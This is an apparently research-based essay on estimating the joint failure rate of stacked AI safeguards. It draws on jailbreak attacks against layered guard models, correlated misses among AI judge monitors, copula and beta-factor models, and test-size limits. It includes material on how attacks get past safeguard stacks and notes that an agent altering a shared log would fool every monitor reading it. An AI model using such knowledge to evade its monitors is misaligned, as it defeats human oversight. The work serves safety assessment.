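The guard model was so much stronger than the others that it largely determined the result of the full stack. The attacker beat all seven safeguards on 2.3 per cent of attempts and the guard alone on 3 per cent, too small a difference to detect with 300 attempts. Alotaibi and Ahmed therefore also tested the other six without it:

| How to estimate the success rate against six safeguards | Result |
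|---|---|
| Multiply the six separate rates | 14% |
| Count the attempts that succeeded against every safeguard separately | 47% |
| Attack the assembled stack | 57% |
| Strongest single safeguard, for comparison | 65% |

The second row accounts for the overlap between failures because it comes from the joint record and not from multiplication, but its estimate was still too low. Based on the separate tests, a developer would expect six layers to improve on the best single layer by 17 percentage points. The assembled stack improved on it by only 7. On Llama-2, the composed estimate was 1.3 per cent and the measured rate was 6.3 per cent, no better than the strongest layer alone.

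On Vicuna, each of four two-safeguard stacks did 7 to 9 points worse than its composed estimate, and none did better than the stronger of its two safeguards. Stacking these pairs gave no measurable gain, though in other cases correlation may only reduce the gain.

In an earlier version of the same preprint, the composed estimate was too high. It predicted a 19 per cent success rate against six safeguards, but the attack on the assembled stack never succeeded because the attacker found no prompt that satisfied all six at once. The revised version repeated every attack three times, and the composed estimate was too low in all three runs. A composed estimate can evidently be too high or too low, and a stack's apparent strength depends partly on how well the attacker searched.

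The ranking of the safeguards also changed with the attack method. The guard model let through 3 per cent of attacks with the main method but 19 per cent with a second method, which had about a thirtieth of the search budget. All the other safeguards did better against the second method, as expected given its smaller search budget. Using 3 per cent as the guard's miss rate in a risk budget would assume that attackers will keep to the method it handles well.

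### What the extra layers cost

Stacking safeguards also increased false alarms on Vicuna. The unprotected model refused 8 of 100 harmless requests that resembled the harmful ones, and the seven-layer stack refused 83. When tested separately, the safeguards refused only 60 of these requests between them. The other 23 refusals appeared only when the safeguards ran together, since some of them change the prompt or answer that others inspect. The stack also refused 398 of a second set of 400 harmless requests.

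On Llama-2, none of 300 attempts beat all seven safeguards, but the stack also refused every harmless request, so it is of little practical use. Its strength is also hard to measure, because zero successes in 300 attempts is consistent, at 95 per cent confidence, with a true success rate of up to about 1 in 100 for this attacker. That is 10,000 times the joint miss rate in the running example. Alotaibi and Ahmed note that the analysis is informative only where safeguards sometimes fail, and say that finding a method that works for effective safeguards is an open problem.

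## Why pairwise correlation misses total failure

A formula gives the joint miss rate of two safeguards from their individual miss rates and their failure correlation φ, but no formula does the same for three safeguards from their pairwise correlations. An engineer can know every safeguard's miss rate and every pair's joint miss rate exactly and still not know how often all three fail together.

### Two stacks with the same pairs

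Suppose that threats come in four equally common kinds, and that two developers each build a stack from three safeguards, A, B and C. The table lists which safeguards miss each kind:

| Kind of threat | Misses in the first stack | Misses in the second stack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | A, B and C |
| 2 | A and B | A |
| 3 | A and C | B |
| 4 | B and C | C |

Suppose two stacks each have three safeguards. In both stacks, each safeguard misses half of all threats and each pair misses a quarter of them together. Independent failures would give the same rate for pairs, so the correlation φ is 0 for every pair. But no threat gets past all three safeguards in the first stack, while a quarter of threats do in the second. Multiplying the three miss rates gives an eighth, which is wrong for both stacks.

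The example comes from a proof in Chen's June 2026 preprint, *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* Chen calls the mathematics classical and applies it to groups of AI models.

In the running example, suppose that each safeguard misses 1 in 100 threats and that tests show every pair to be independent. All three could still miss the same threat anywhere from never to 1 time in 10,000, which is 100 times the claimed rate. If φ is 0.1 for every pair, the upper limit rises to 1.09 in 1,000 and the lower limit stays at zero. In general, if each safeguard misses with probability p and both safeguards in any pair miss with probability a, the joint miss rate of all three lies between max(0, 2a − p) and a.

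When safeguards' misses overlap heavily, their pairwise miss rates confine the joint miss rate to a narrow range. For Yang's three Claude judges, the pair rates allowed a joint miss rate between about 3.5 and 5.2 per cent, and the observed rate was 4.6 per cent. Pair rates are least informative when misses are rare and mostly separate, which is what developers of good safeguards hope for.

### The one-factor copula, step by step

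Analysts who have only pairwise figures need an assumption to fill the gap. The usual one is a Gaussian copula, a model in which failures depend on hidden scores that follow the bell curve. Its simplest version uses one shared factor and works in four steps:

- For every threat, each safeguard gets a score Z = √ρ·U + √(1 − ρ)·ξ. U is the same for all the safeguards and represents how easy the threat is. ξ is the safeguard's own luck. Both follow the standard bell curve, and ρ is the correlation between the scores of two safeguards.
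- A safeguard misses the threat if its score falls below a cut-off τ, which the analyst sets to match the miss rate. For a miss rate of 1 in 100, τ is −2.33.
- The analyst chooses the ρ that reproduces the joint miss rate observed for pairs. With many safeguards, one average value of ρ usually has to serve for all of them.
- Once U is fixed, the misses are independent. The analyst calculates the chance of a miss at each value of U, raises it to the power n for n safeguards, and averages over the bell curve.

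The last step is Eckhardt and Lee's E[θⁿ] again, with the copula's assumption that difficulty θ varies smoothly from threat to threat and stays below 1 as long as ρ is below 1. The model therefore contains no threat that is certain to defeat every safeguard.

The beta-factor example, in which each safeguard misses 1 in 100 threats and β is 0.05, shows what this assumption does. A copula with a ρ of 0.31 reproduces the joint miss rate of any two safeguards, but it gives very different answers for larger stacks:

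| Safeguards | True joint miss rate | Copula that matches the pairs | True rate divided by copula estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.90 in 10,000 | 5.90 in 10,000 | 1 |
| 3 | 5.01 in 10,000 | 0.80 in 10,000 | 6 |
| 5 | 5.00 in 10,000 | 0.05 in 10,000 | about 100 |
| 10 | 5.00 in 10,000 | 0.001 in 10,000 | about 4,600 |

For three safeguards, the copula's estimate is 80 times the claimed one in a million, which is far better than multiplication but still only a sixth of the true rate. The same pair rate can come from a few threats that beat every safeguard or from a larger number that are moderately hard to stop, and the copula assumes the second. Under the fitted copula, a threat harder to stop than 99.9 per cent of others gets past each safeguard only 24 per cent of the time, whereas in the true model 1 threat in 2,000 gets past all of them every time.

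The all-fail rate is the share of cases on which every model in a pool fails. For a stack in which any one safeguard can stop a threat, it equals the joint miss rate. Chen proves the general result for mixtures in which a fixed share of cases defeats every model and the rest defeat each model independently. As the pool grows, the true all-fail rate levels off at the fixed share while the copula's estimate goes to zero, so the ratio of the true rate to the estimate grows without limit.

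### The same model in finance

Banks used the Gaussian copula to price credit derivatives, whose value depends on how many borrowers default together. *The Devil Is in the Tails* (Donnelly and Embrechts, 2010) discusses the model's drawbacks in light of the 2007–2008 financial crisis. An October 2001 article in the magazine *Risk* had pointed out the model's blind spot, according to the magazine's retrospective *Risk 25*.

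RiskLab, a research group at ETH Zurich, credits the underlying result to the statistician Masaaki Sibuya in its slides. If two bell-curve variables have any correlation below 1, the chance that one is extreme when the other is extreme approaches zero as the threshold moves further out. An analyst who measures ρ on weak safeguards and uses the same value for much better ones therefore assumes that the shared fraction of misses shrinks as the safeguards improve.

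*Crashing Together, Rallying Apart* (2026) found the same weakness using the prices of 13 cryptocurrencies over 2,076 days. A Gaussian copula with the same correlations as the real market understated how often many of the coins crashed on the same day. It produced scattered partial falls, whereas the real market tended to fall all at once.

### Sixty-seven models and 17 questions

Chen's main experiment testing the copula on AI models used 67 chat models from 21 providers, ranging from GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to small open models. The questions came from MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems. All 67 models answered 330 of the questions, and a program compared their answers with the key. All 67 were wrong on the same 17 questions, an all-fail rate of 0.052 (95 per cent interval 0.030 to 0.081).

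The best single model got 16.4 per cent of the questions wrong. If a referee could always recognise a right answer when any model gave one, adding the other 66 models would reduce the failure rate to 5.2 per cent, about a third of that. Chen's central point is that no system combining these models can do better, whether it routes questions to different models, takes a vote or passes hard questions to a stronger model, because it can't be right when all its members are wrong.

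Chen then estimated the all-fail rate from pairwise data in three ways:

| Method | Estimated all-fail rate | Observed rate divided by estimate |
|---|---|---|
| One-factor Gaussian copula, average ρ of 0.78 | 0.021 | 2.5 |
| Gaussian copula with a separate ρ for each pair | 0.023 | 2.25 |
| Clayton copula, which allows joint extremes | 0.026 | 1.96 |
| Observed | 0.052 | 1 |

The 90 per cent interval for the factor of 2.5 is 1.7 to 3.4. Using the full table of correlations hardly helped, so the problem isn't that one average hides differences between pairs. The 2,211 separate estimates in the table were not mathematically consistent with one another, and making them consistent lowered the average ρ from 0.78 to 0.74. Chen notes that this adjustment probably makes the factor of 2.25 slightly too large.

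The gap also grew with the number of models. When Chen repeated the comparison on random pools of different sizes drawn from the 67, the ratio rose steadily from 1.0 for pairs, where the copula fits by construction, to a median of 2.5. In an earlier test with 15 models, the gap remained when the pool contained only one model per provider, so it doesn't depend on the extra similarity between models from the same company.

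### Do some questions defeat everyone?

Chen explains the excess as a "common-mode atom", a group of questions that every model fails. In the nuclear models, these questions would be lethal shocks. The explanation is reasonable, because none of the copulas that match the pairs also match the total failures, but the evidence for it is thin. A copula with no such group already predicts that all 67 models will fail on about 7 of the 330 questions, so the excess is about ten questions.

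A question that all 67 models fail may still be solvable. If each model independently had a 95 per cent chance of failing on it, all 67 would fail about 3 per cent of the time. Chen left out models that reason at length before answering, and some of those might solve some of the 17 questions.

A wrong entry in the answer key would also make every model appear to fail. For the programming test, Chen guarded against this by keeping only problems whose known solution passed the grader. The other tests give similar all-fail rates from even fewer events:

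| Test | Models | Questions that every model failed | All-fail rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 67 | 17 of 330 | 0.052 | 0.030 to 0.081 |
| Harder competition mathematics | 67 | 13 of 298 | 0.044 | 0.023 to 0.073 |
| Competitive programming | 18 | 5 of 63 | 0.079 | 0.026 to 0.176 |
| Science, free response | 18 | 10 of 79 | 0.127 | 0.062 to 0.220 |
| Science, multiple choice | 52 | 0 of 130 | 0 | up to 0.03 |

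On the harder mathematics questions, the one-factor copula underestimated the all-fail rate by a factor of 8.3, but Chen warns against reading this as stronger joint failure. The all-fail rate was lower than on MATH-500, and the copula's estimate fell further because the pairwise correlation was lower. At the same correlation, the factor would have been 3.3. On programming, the factor was 3.1, with an interval from 1.5 to 6.2.

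The last two rows of the table use the same collection of graduate-level science questions. With four options to choose from, at least one model in a large pool will often pick the right one by luck. Chen removed the options, had five language models grade the answers by majority vote, and found ten questions that every model failed, out of the 79 for which every model had produced a complete answer. That rate falls to 0.038 if one favourable grader is enough to pass an answer and rises to 0.241 if all five must agree. Models did much worse on the questions left out, so the true rate may be higher.

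### Putting the wrong correlation into the copula

Chen claimed in an earlier version of the analysis that the copula underestimated the all-fail rate by a factor of 32. That version mistakenly used φ, the correlation between right-or-wrong records, as if it were ρ, the correlation between the hidden scores. Reducing a score to pass or fail discards information, which makes φ smaller than ρ. On MATH-500, the average φ was 0.53 and the average ρ was 0.78. Using φ gives an estimated all-fail rate of 0.0016 and using ρ gives 0.021, so most of the apparent gap came from this mistake.

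The error is worse for safeguards that rarely miss. In the beta-factor example, φ is 0.05 and the matching ρ is 0.31. An analyst who used 0.05 for ρ would estimate that two safeguards miss the same threat 1.4 times in 10,000, but the rate in the data used to calculate φ is 5.9 in 10,000. Comparing the copula's joint miss rate for each pair with the data would catch the mistake.

### A study that found the copula accurate

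Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, use the same copula to choose which models to combine. They turned medical exam questions into 8,366 true-or-false questions, put them to 12 models, and found a ρ for each pair. They then simulated errors from the copula and compared the simulated and real distributions of how many models failed on the same question. They report a close match, both on this test and with 13 models on questions from a general knowledge test.

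Under a Gaussian copula, if many equally accurate models share the same correlation ρ, the error rate of a majority vote approaches Φ(Φ⁻¹(e)/√ρ), where e is each model's error rate and Φ(x) is the share of the bell curve below x. For models that are wrong 25 per cent of the time with a ρ of 0.55, the error rate stays above about 18 per cent however many vote. The copula gives no such floor for a stack in which any one safeguard is enough, because the estimated joint miss rate keeps falling towards zero as the developer adds safeguards. A developer could therefore take the voting floor as a sign that the copula is cautious, then use it for a stack and get an estimate that is far too optimistic.

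The two preprints disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Turkmen and colleagues used 12 or 13 models, while Chen's gap was largest at 67. Their questions were true-or-false, and Chen found almost no total failures when models could choose from a list. They also wanted to lower an ensemble's average error, which a rare total failure barely affects, whereas a catastrophe budget depends on that rare outcome. And they judged the fit by comparing charts of the whole distribution, where a mismatch in the rarest outcome is hard to see.

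### From wrong answers to missed threats

The mathematical part of Chen's argument applies directly to safeguards. Pairwise correlations don't generally determine how often three safeguards fail together. If a fixed share of threats beats every safeguard, however many the developer adds, then for a large enough stack, a copula fitted to pairs will underestimate how often all the safeguards fail. With only three safeguards, the size and direction of the error depend on how the other misses overlap.

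The rates measured in Chen's experiment do not carry over to filters, because failing to solve a mathematics problem is different from approving a harmful action, and nobody in the experiment was trying to make the models fail. The format also differs, since a filter chooses between two outputs, but this does not protect it in the way that multiple choice protected Chen's models. A model that doesn't know an answer may guess correctly, whereas a filter that detects nothing wrong with an action normally lets it through. Yang's judges only had to give a verdict on each action, and nearly 5 per cent of the dangerous ones still got past three of them.

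Chen's factor of 2.5 applies to a pool of 67 models, which is very different from a stack of three safeguards. For three models that often fail, the error can be small. If each fails on 30 per cent of questions, including 5 per cent that are too hard for any model, all three fail on 6.7 per cent, and a copula that matches their pairwise failure rates gives 5.3 per cent. The copula's figure is too low by a factor of only 1.3, compared with 6 for the safeguards that each miss 1 in 100. The copula does worse for the safeguards because, at that rate, separate misses almost never coincide, so the shared cause accounts for nearly all the joint misses.

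## How much a multiplied budget overstates safety

Engineers who budget for stacked safeguards usually multiply the miss rates without using a copula or any other model of dependence. The overstatement factor measures the resulting error: it is the actual joint miss rate divided by the product of the separate miss rates. In Fleming's beta-factor model, n safeguards that each miss a fraction p of threats have a joint miss rate of ((1 − β)p)ⁿ + βp. Dividing this by pⁿ gives

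overstatement factor = (1 − β)ⁿ + β/pⁿ⁻¹

The (1 − β)ⁿ term covers misses that coincide by chance, and it never exceeds 1. The other term covers the shared cause and accounts for nearly all of the error. If β is 0, the factor is 1 and multiplying is correct. If β is 1, the factor is 1/pⁿ⁻¹, the largest value possible for safeguards with equal miss rates.

For three safeguards, the factors are:

| Each safeguard misses | Claimed joint miss rate | β = 0.01 | β = 0.05 | β = 0.46 | Largest possible |
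|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 1,000 | 2.0 | 5.9 | 46 | 100 |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 101 | 501 | 4,600 | 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000,000,000 | 10,001 | 50,001 | 460,000 | 1,000,000 |

A β of 0.01 is typical of pumps in American nuclear plants, 0.05 was the handbook value for offshore valves, and 0.46 fits a pair of AI judges.

The middle row is the running example. With one threat a year, the multiplied budget implies one catastrophe every million years, while the three values of β imply one about every 9,900, 2,000 and 217 years. Over a century, the multiplied budget puts the chance of a catastrophe at 1 in 10,000, but with a β of 0.46 it is 37 per cent.

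Adding safeguards makes the multiplied budget less accurate, because the actual risk barely changes after the second. When each safeguard misses 1 in 100 and β is 0.05, the actual risk is 5.9 times the budgeted risk with two safeguards, 501 times with three and 50,001 times with four.

### Why better safeguards make the error larger

If the miss rate of each of three safeguards falls to a tenth of its value, the product of the miss rates falls by a factor of 1,000, but the shared term βp falls by a factor of only 10. The overstatement factor therefore becomes 100 times larger.

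This can mislead an engineer who tests early versions of the safeguards. At a β of 0.01 and a miss rate of 1 in 10, the multiplied figure is too low by a factor of two, which looks tolerable in a rough risk estimate. If the engineer keeps multiplying after the miss rate improves to 1 in 100, the figure is too low by a factor of 100.

Sakharov writes the joint failure probability of two barriers in a slightly different way:

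q_cc + (1 − q_cc) × q₁ × q₂

Here q_cc is the probability that a common cause defeats both barriers, and q₁ and q₂ are the barriers' failure probabilities when it doesn't. Unlike βp, q_cc does not automatically shrink when the barriers improve. If better safeguards reduce the miss rate to 1 in 1,000 but the shared cause still defeats all of them 5 times in 10,000, the factor is 500,000, ten times the figure in the table.

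### A β fitted to AI judges

The 0.46 comes from Claude Haiku and Claude Opus, the judges in Yang's study that each missed 10.5 per cent of the dangerous actions and missed 5.2 per cent together. Putting these figures into Fleming's formula gives

((1 − β) × 0.105)² + β × 0.105 = 0.052

and so β is about 0.46. In this fit, the shared cause accounts for 4.9 of the 5.2 percentage points and coincidence for the other 0.3.

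The β of 0.46 is calculated here from Yang's counts, since Yang did not estimate a beta factor. The 95 per cent interval for the joint miss rate, about 3.5 to 7.3 per cent, corresponds to a β between 0.28 and 0.69. If escalations to a human count as misses, dividing each pair of judges' joint miss rate by the geometric mean of their two miss rates gives values from 0.37 to 0.65 across the six pairs.

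A shared cause estimated from Haiku and Opus predicts that about 27 actions get past those two and Sonnet together, and 26 did. But it predicts 31 joint misses for each pair that includes Sonnet, while Haiku and Sonnet actually shared 43 and Opus and Sonnet shared 49. Some causes evidently make two judges miss an action that the third catches, which the plain beta-factor model doesn't allow. Adding the OpenAI judge to the three Claude judges, with escalations counted as misses, cut the joint misses from 32 to 19. If the shared cause made every judge fail, that number would have barely changed, so a β estimated from one pair can overstate the risk of a larger, more varied stack.

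The fitted β also includes the effect of uneven difficulty, which Yang could not reliably separate from flaws the judges share. This doesn't change the joint miss rate in Yang's data, but it makes 0.46 a poor guide to how much a developer would gain by replacing one of the models.

Applying 0.46 to safeguards that miss only 1 in 100 also assumes that shared misses become rarer at the same pace as separate ones, which nobody has measured. Another plausible assumption is that the number of multiplication-equivalent layers stays constant. Yang's three Claude judges counted as 1.47 layers, so three judges that each miss 1 in 100 would have a joint miss rate of 0.01 to the power 1.47, or about 1.1 in 1,000. The overstatement factor would then be about 1,100 instead of 4,600. Both factors are far above 1, but the fourfold difference between them comes entirely from the choice of assumption.

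Engineers have rarely had to use a β this high. For pairs of motor-driven pumps that fail to start, Ma and colleagues give a shared fraction of 0.0107, which corresponds to a β of 0.01 to 0.02 depending on how the plants schedule their tests. The judges' β is about 20 to 40 times as high. Environmental causes, the worst group for the pumps, have a shared fraction of only 0.0347. *Quantitative Evaluation of Common Cause Failures* (2022), on digital control systems in nuclear plants, describes a score sheet by Humphreys for use when there are no failure data. The analyst grades the design on eight sub-factors, adds the scores and divides by 51,000. The best grade on every sub-factor gives a β of 0.001 and the worst gives 0.3, so the two judges' β is higher than any value the sheet can produce.

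The multiplied budget would overstate safety even with a low β. If the three safeguards had the pumps' β of 0.0107, and every shared cause defeated all three, the probability of all three failing would be 108 times the claimed one in a million.

### What a budget of one in a million requires

The formula can also start from the budget and give the miss rate that each safeguard needs. When the shared cause dominates, the joint miss rate is close to βp, so

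required miss rate ≈ budget / β

For a budget of one in a million and a β of 0.05, each safeguard by itself may miss only 2 threats in 100,000. Multiplication would have allowed it to miss 1 in 100. The table gives the requirement for each of three safeguards at several budgets, again with one threat a year:

| Yearly budget | By multiplication | β = 0.01 | β = 0.05 | β = 0.46 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
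| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 22 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 500 | 1 in 4,600 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 46 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 46,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 50,000 | 1 in 460,000 |

In the bottom row, where β is 0.05, each safeguard has to be 500 times better than multiplication suggests. This matches the overstatement factor because the joint miss rate falls only in proportion to p once most joint misses come from the shared cause.

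A single safeguard would have to miss no more than one threat in a million to meet the budget. Stacking still helps, because each safeguard can then miss 1 in 50,000, which is 20 times as many. But two such safeguards meet the budget almost as well as three.

### How much testing can prove

A developer could avoid choosing β by testing the whole stack and counting joint misses. If the true joint miss rate is q, the chance of seeing no joint miss in N independent cases is (1 − q)ᴺ. Setting this equal to 5 per cent gives q ≈ 3/N, known as the rule of three. After N cases with no joint miss, the developer can therefore be 95 per cent confident only that the rate is below about 3/N. Reaching a bound of one in a million takes about three million such cases.

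Yang's study, the largest of the AI-judge studies described here that measured joint misses, had 560 dangerous actions. Even if the stack had caught all of them, the result would have supported only the claim that the joint miss rate was below about 1 in 190, a limit more than 5,000 times the budget. In one of Yang's three collections, no action got past both the rules and any judge, but with only 129 dangerous actions in the collection, the joint miss rate could still be as high as 2.3 per cent.

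*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the same rule to eight published test suites for AI models. The largest has 2,100 questions, and a clean result on it would support a harm rate of at most 1 in 701. A suite this size is large enough to check each safeguard in the running example, since 299 clean cases are enough to support a miss rate of 1 in 100, but it is too small to check the product of their miss rates.

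A stack that is much worse than claimed can also produce a clean record. With a β of 0.05, the three safeguards in the running example miss the same threat 5 times in 10,000. A test of 560 cases would still show no joint miss 76 per cent of the time, while a test of about 6,000 would have a 95 per cent chance of showing at least one. A developer can therefore disprove a badly wrong budget with a few thousand cases, but needs millions to prove a correct one.

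A stack that just meets the budget would usually fail a test that requires three million cases without a joint miss. With a true joint miss rate of exactly one in a million, it has only a 5 per cent chance of passing. A stack with a tenth of that miss rate would pass 74 per cent of the time. If one joint miss occurs, the developer needs about 4.7 million cases in total to support the same claim.

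Testing the safeguards separately doesn't solve this problem. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) study AI agents that must pass several milestones to complete a dangerous task. The mathematics is the same as for a threat that must get past several safeguards. If the chance of passing each milestone never exceeds its tested rate, whatever happened earlier, then 100 clean tests at each of three milestones are enough to support a one-in-a-million chance of passing all three in a single run. If the outcomes can instead depend on one another in any way, a result by Bishop and Povyakalo that the paper cites shows that separate tests are no better than tests of the whole system. The developer then needs three million clean tests in total instead of 300.

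Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues also show how much the risk depends on how far a failed attempt sets the attacker back. Suppose three safeguards each fail independently 1 time in 100, and an attacker can make 100 attempts in total, each against one safeguard. If every failure sends the attacker back to the first safeguard, the chance of beating all three is about 1 in 10,000. If the attacker keeps the progress already made, it is about 1 in 13. A budget based on a single pass through the safeguards would greatly understate the risk in the second case, even with a β of zero.

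The three million cases must also be independent and resemble real threats. Test writers often produce many prompts from one template, which models tend to respond to similarly. Kaur corrects for this with the formula that Fortuna and Bertalanič applied to averaged estimates. For families of 25 prompts with a correlation of 0.1, the effective number of cases falls by a factor of 3.4, so the developer would need roughly ten million prompts. Kaur calls this correction an approximation.

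Kaur also compared two well-known sets of harmful prompts, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real queries to chatbots. The benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to each other as to the real queries. The real queries came from ordinary users, not attackers, and Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks. Without some reason to think the test cases resemble real threats, a test with no misses sets no upper limit on the miss rate in real use.

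Tests that better distinguish safe models from unsafe ones can reduce the number needed. Kaur's illustrative example is an attack campaign that succeeds against 90 per cent of unsafe models and 10 per cent of safe ones. A single failed campaign is then as informative as about 4,400 clean prompts from a fixed benchmark, if the benchmark has to tell a harm rate of 1 in 1,000 from 1 in 2,000. But the developer must measure both success rates, which requires a reference model known to be unsafe. An attacker's hundred attempts within one campaign count as one trial, because each attempt builds on the last. Such a campaign gives good evidence about whether a skilled attacker can get past the safeguards, but it doesn't directly give the yearly frequency that a catastrophe budget needs.

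### Budgets that are hardly affected

Budgets that add probabilities avoid this problem without assuming independence, because the sum is an upper limit however the failures overlap. They can still require a lot of evidence. In the earlier example based on Banerjee and Raju's scheme, each component had an allowance of 1 in 300,000 at each step. The scheme subtracts the predictor's calibration error from that allowance, so the error has to be smaller than the allowance. It would take about 900,000 clean cases to support a figure that small for one component at one step.

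Adding the risks of separate hazards also doesn't correct an estimate that came from multiplying miss rates. A budget of three in a million might include one in a million for each of three hazards. If the estimate for one hazard comes from multiplying the miss rates of the three safeguards, and β is 0.05, the total is really about 503 in a million.

Short stacks of weak safeguards are another exception. With a β of 0.05, three safeguards that each miss half of all threats have an overstatement factor of 1.06, and three that each miss 30 per cent have a factor of 1.4. At a β of 0.46 the factors are 2.0 and 5.3, still far below the 4,600 in the running example. The multiplied figure is roughly right because independent failures often coincide in such a stack, but the stack lets through between 3 and 25 per cent of threats, so it is useless by itself for a catastrophe budget. For a long stack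 of weak safeguards, the multiplied figure can be far too low. With Zio's fifteen components, which each fail 1 time in 5, a β of only 0.01 makes it too low by a factor of about 61 million.

Multiplying miss rates can also give a roughly accurate estimate for safeguards that work in different ways. In Yang's main data, with escalations counted as catches, the product roughly matched how often the hand-written rules and a Claude judge missed the same action.

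If the safeguards improve, a developer would have to measure the pair again before multiplying the new miss rates. The 95 per cent interval for the rules and Opus allows a joint miss rate of up to 2.6 per cent, compared with the 1.4 per cent predicted by multiplying. A β of about 0.12 would produce 2.6 per cent, so the data can't rule out a shared cause of that size. At the measured miss rates, such a cause would make the multiplied figure too low by a factor of less than two. If both safeguards improved until they each missed 1 in 100 and β stayed at 0.12, the factor would be about 13.

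## Ways to restore independence or to budget without it

In Yang's study, hand-written rules and an AI judge failed together about as often as multiplying their failure rates predicts, while pairs of judges failed together far more often. Nuclear engineers have long tried to design safeguards that fail independently. *Redundancy, Diversity, Segregation and Layout of Structures, Systems and Components* (2023), guidance for inspectors at Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation, defines the measures they use. Redundancy provides spare parts that can do the same job, which protects against random failures but not against a cause that can reach every spare. Designers therefore add diversity, which gives the parts different attributes, and segregation, which puts distance or a barrier between them, such as a fire wall between two diesel generators.

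### Separation and different working principles

ONR distinguishes functional dependencies, such as a shared power supply, from spatial ones, such as a shared room, and inherent ones, which come from shared characteristics. AI safeguards can have all three. For example, three monitors may read the same activity log, run on a server that the monitored agent can reach, and derive from the same base model. Giving each monitor a different base model removes only the inherent dependency. If the agent can alter the log, all three monitors will still read the same false record.

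ONR's *Safety Assessment Principles for Nuclear Facilities* (2014), which inspectors use to judge a plant's safety case, lists several ways to make parts diverse, including different working principles, physical methods, design teams, manufacturers and operating conditions. For AI, a different manufacturer seems to help much less than a different working principle, since Yang's judges overlapped about as much across companies as within one. IEEE 1012, the engineering standard for independent verification, calls for technical, managerial and financial independence, as Ghanem notes, but two companies can meet all of these conditions and still license the same model.

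According to ONR, the IAEA expects designers who rely on diversity to demonstrate that the type of diversity they chose reduces common-cause failure as much as they claim. For AI safeguards, this means running them on the same cases, because a list of suppliers doesn't show how often the safeguards fail together.

In 1993 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) began requiring a diverse means of performing any safety function that a shared software fault could disable. A 2011 NRC guide, quoted by Ashmore and colleagues, warned that a design error in the software of redundant channels could defeat a safety function, and that some form of diversity might then be necessary. In 2023 the commissioners added a second route, in which applicants must still analyse the shared fault but can use a risk assessment to justify other measures. This route depends on a credible probability for the fault,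 which is hard to obtain for plant software and harder for AI models that change every few months.

Aviation engineers usually give diversity no numerical credit. Under DO-178C, the industry's main software standard, developers can use dissimilar versions of a program as extra protection, but Ashmore and colleagues report that the amount of protection usually can't be measured. Diversity therefore supplements the other assurance work without replacing any of it.

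A long service record doesn't show that redundant software will fail independently. In June 2020, the three primary flight control computers of a China Airlines A330 failed almost simultaneously as the aircraft touched down at Taipei. The crew lost the ground spoilers, thrust reversers and automatic brakes, and stopped the aircraft with manual braking about 30 feet before the end of the runway. The software had supported more than 8.7 million flight cycles, and nobody had observed this type of problem before.

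### How much diversity helps in AI-written code

The best measurements of deliberate diversity in AI come from code-writing models. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the anti-missile experiment and found a threefold gain from majority voting. Of the 48 programs, 27 never failed in a million cases, one failed 10,469 times, and most of the others failed a few hundred times. Majority voting among three programs eliminated the worst program's errors, and no trio failed more than 419 times. But 32 per cent of the trios still failed, on an average of about 416 cases each.

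The reason is that many programs contained the same mistake. The programs had to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, and these used the circle that passes through all three points, which isn't always the smallest one that contains them. If two members of a trio make this mistake, they outvote the third. Changing the language or the agent often made no difference. Among pairs of programs by different agents that both failed at least once, 87 of 158 failed on exactly the same cases. For pairs in different languages, the figure was 81 of 146.

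Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, tested twelve models, five languages and three styles of prompt on 224 programming problems. They calculated how much a majority vote would improve reliability if the programs failed independently. Actual votes delivered 43 per cent of that improvement with three programs and 44 per cent with five. Average reliability rose from 0.88 for one program to 0.90 for three and 0.91 for five.

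The table shows the share of the possible improvement that groups of five achieved, depending on what their members had in common:

| Feature | Same for all five programs | Mixed |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 24% | 44% |
| Language | 37% | 44% |
| Style of prompt | 42% | 44% |

Mixing models helped most, but it gave less than half the benefit that independence would have given. Nogueira and colleagues calculate the independent case as if all tests of a problem were equally hard, so part of the shortfall comes from uneven difficulty. The programs' failures also overlapped more on extreme inputs, such as the largest values a problem allows, which an attacker could choose deliberately. All twelve models date from 2025 or earlier, so the percentages may differ for newer ones.

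Correlation also depended on which models were paired. On a scale where 0 means independence, the least correlated pair scored 0.80 and the most correlated 2.40. A developer can therefore find a less correlated pair by measuring several candidates before choosing one.

Groups of five from a single model were more reliable overall than mixed groups (0.94 against 0.91), probably because many of the single-model groups came from the strongest models. Mixing in a weaker model can therefore make a vote less reliable, though it cannot raise the joint miss rate of a stack.

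A human reviewer works very differently from a language model, but Ghanem argues that the independence this provides is easy to lose. People who read a machine's answer first tend to adopt its assumptions, and people who supervise a usually reliable machine tend to stop checking. Ghanem proposes that reviewers record their own judgement before they see the machine's, and that managers slip known faults into the queue to measure how many the reviewers catch. Experiments on related tasks suggest that recording a judgement first reduces over-reliance. Ghanem hypothesizes that it also lowers the rate at which a reviewer and a model miss the same flaw, and proposes testing this.

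### A limit on what engineers may claim

If nobody can measure how much diversity helps, a regulator can limit the credit that engineers take for it. In the 2014 principles, ONR states that engineers should generally not claim a common-cause failure rate below one per 100,000 demands. ONR judged this to be the lowest figure that current data and methods could reasonably support for a simple system. Complex or novel systems, or a demanding threat, may call for a higher figure, such as 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 1,000. A plant owner with exceptionally good data can argue for a lower one.

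Other authorities have accepted much smaller numbers. Ashmore and colleagues report that, under an American military handbook on airworthiness, engineers may have to show by analysis that a common-mode failure in vehicle control has a probability of one in a billion. The two figures may not refer to the same unit of exposure, but a 10,000-fold difference suggests that the authorities disagree about what analysis can establish.

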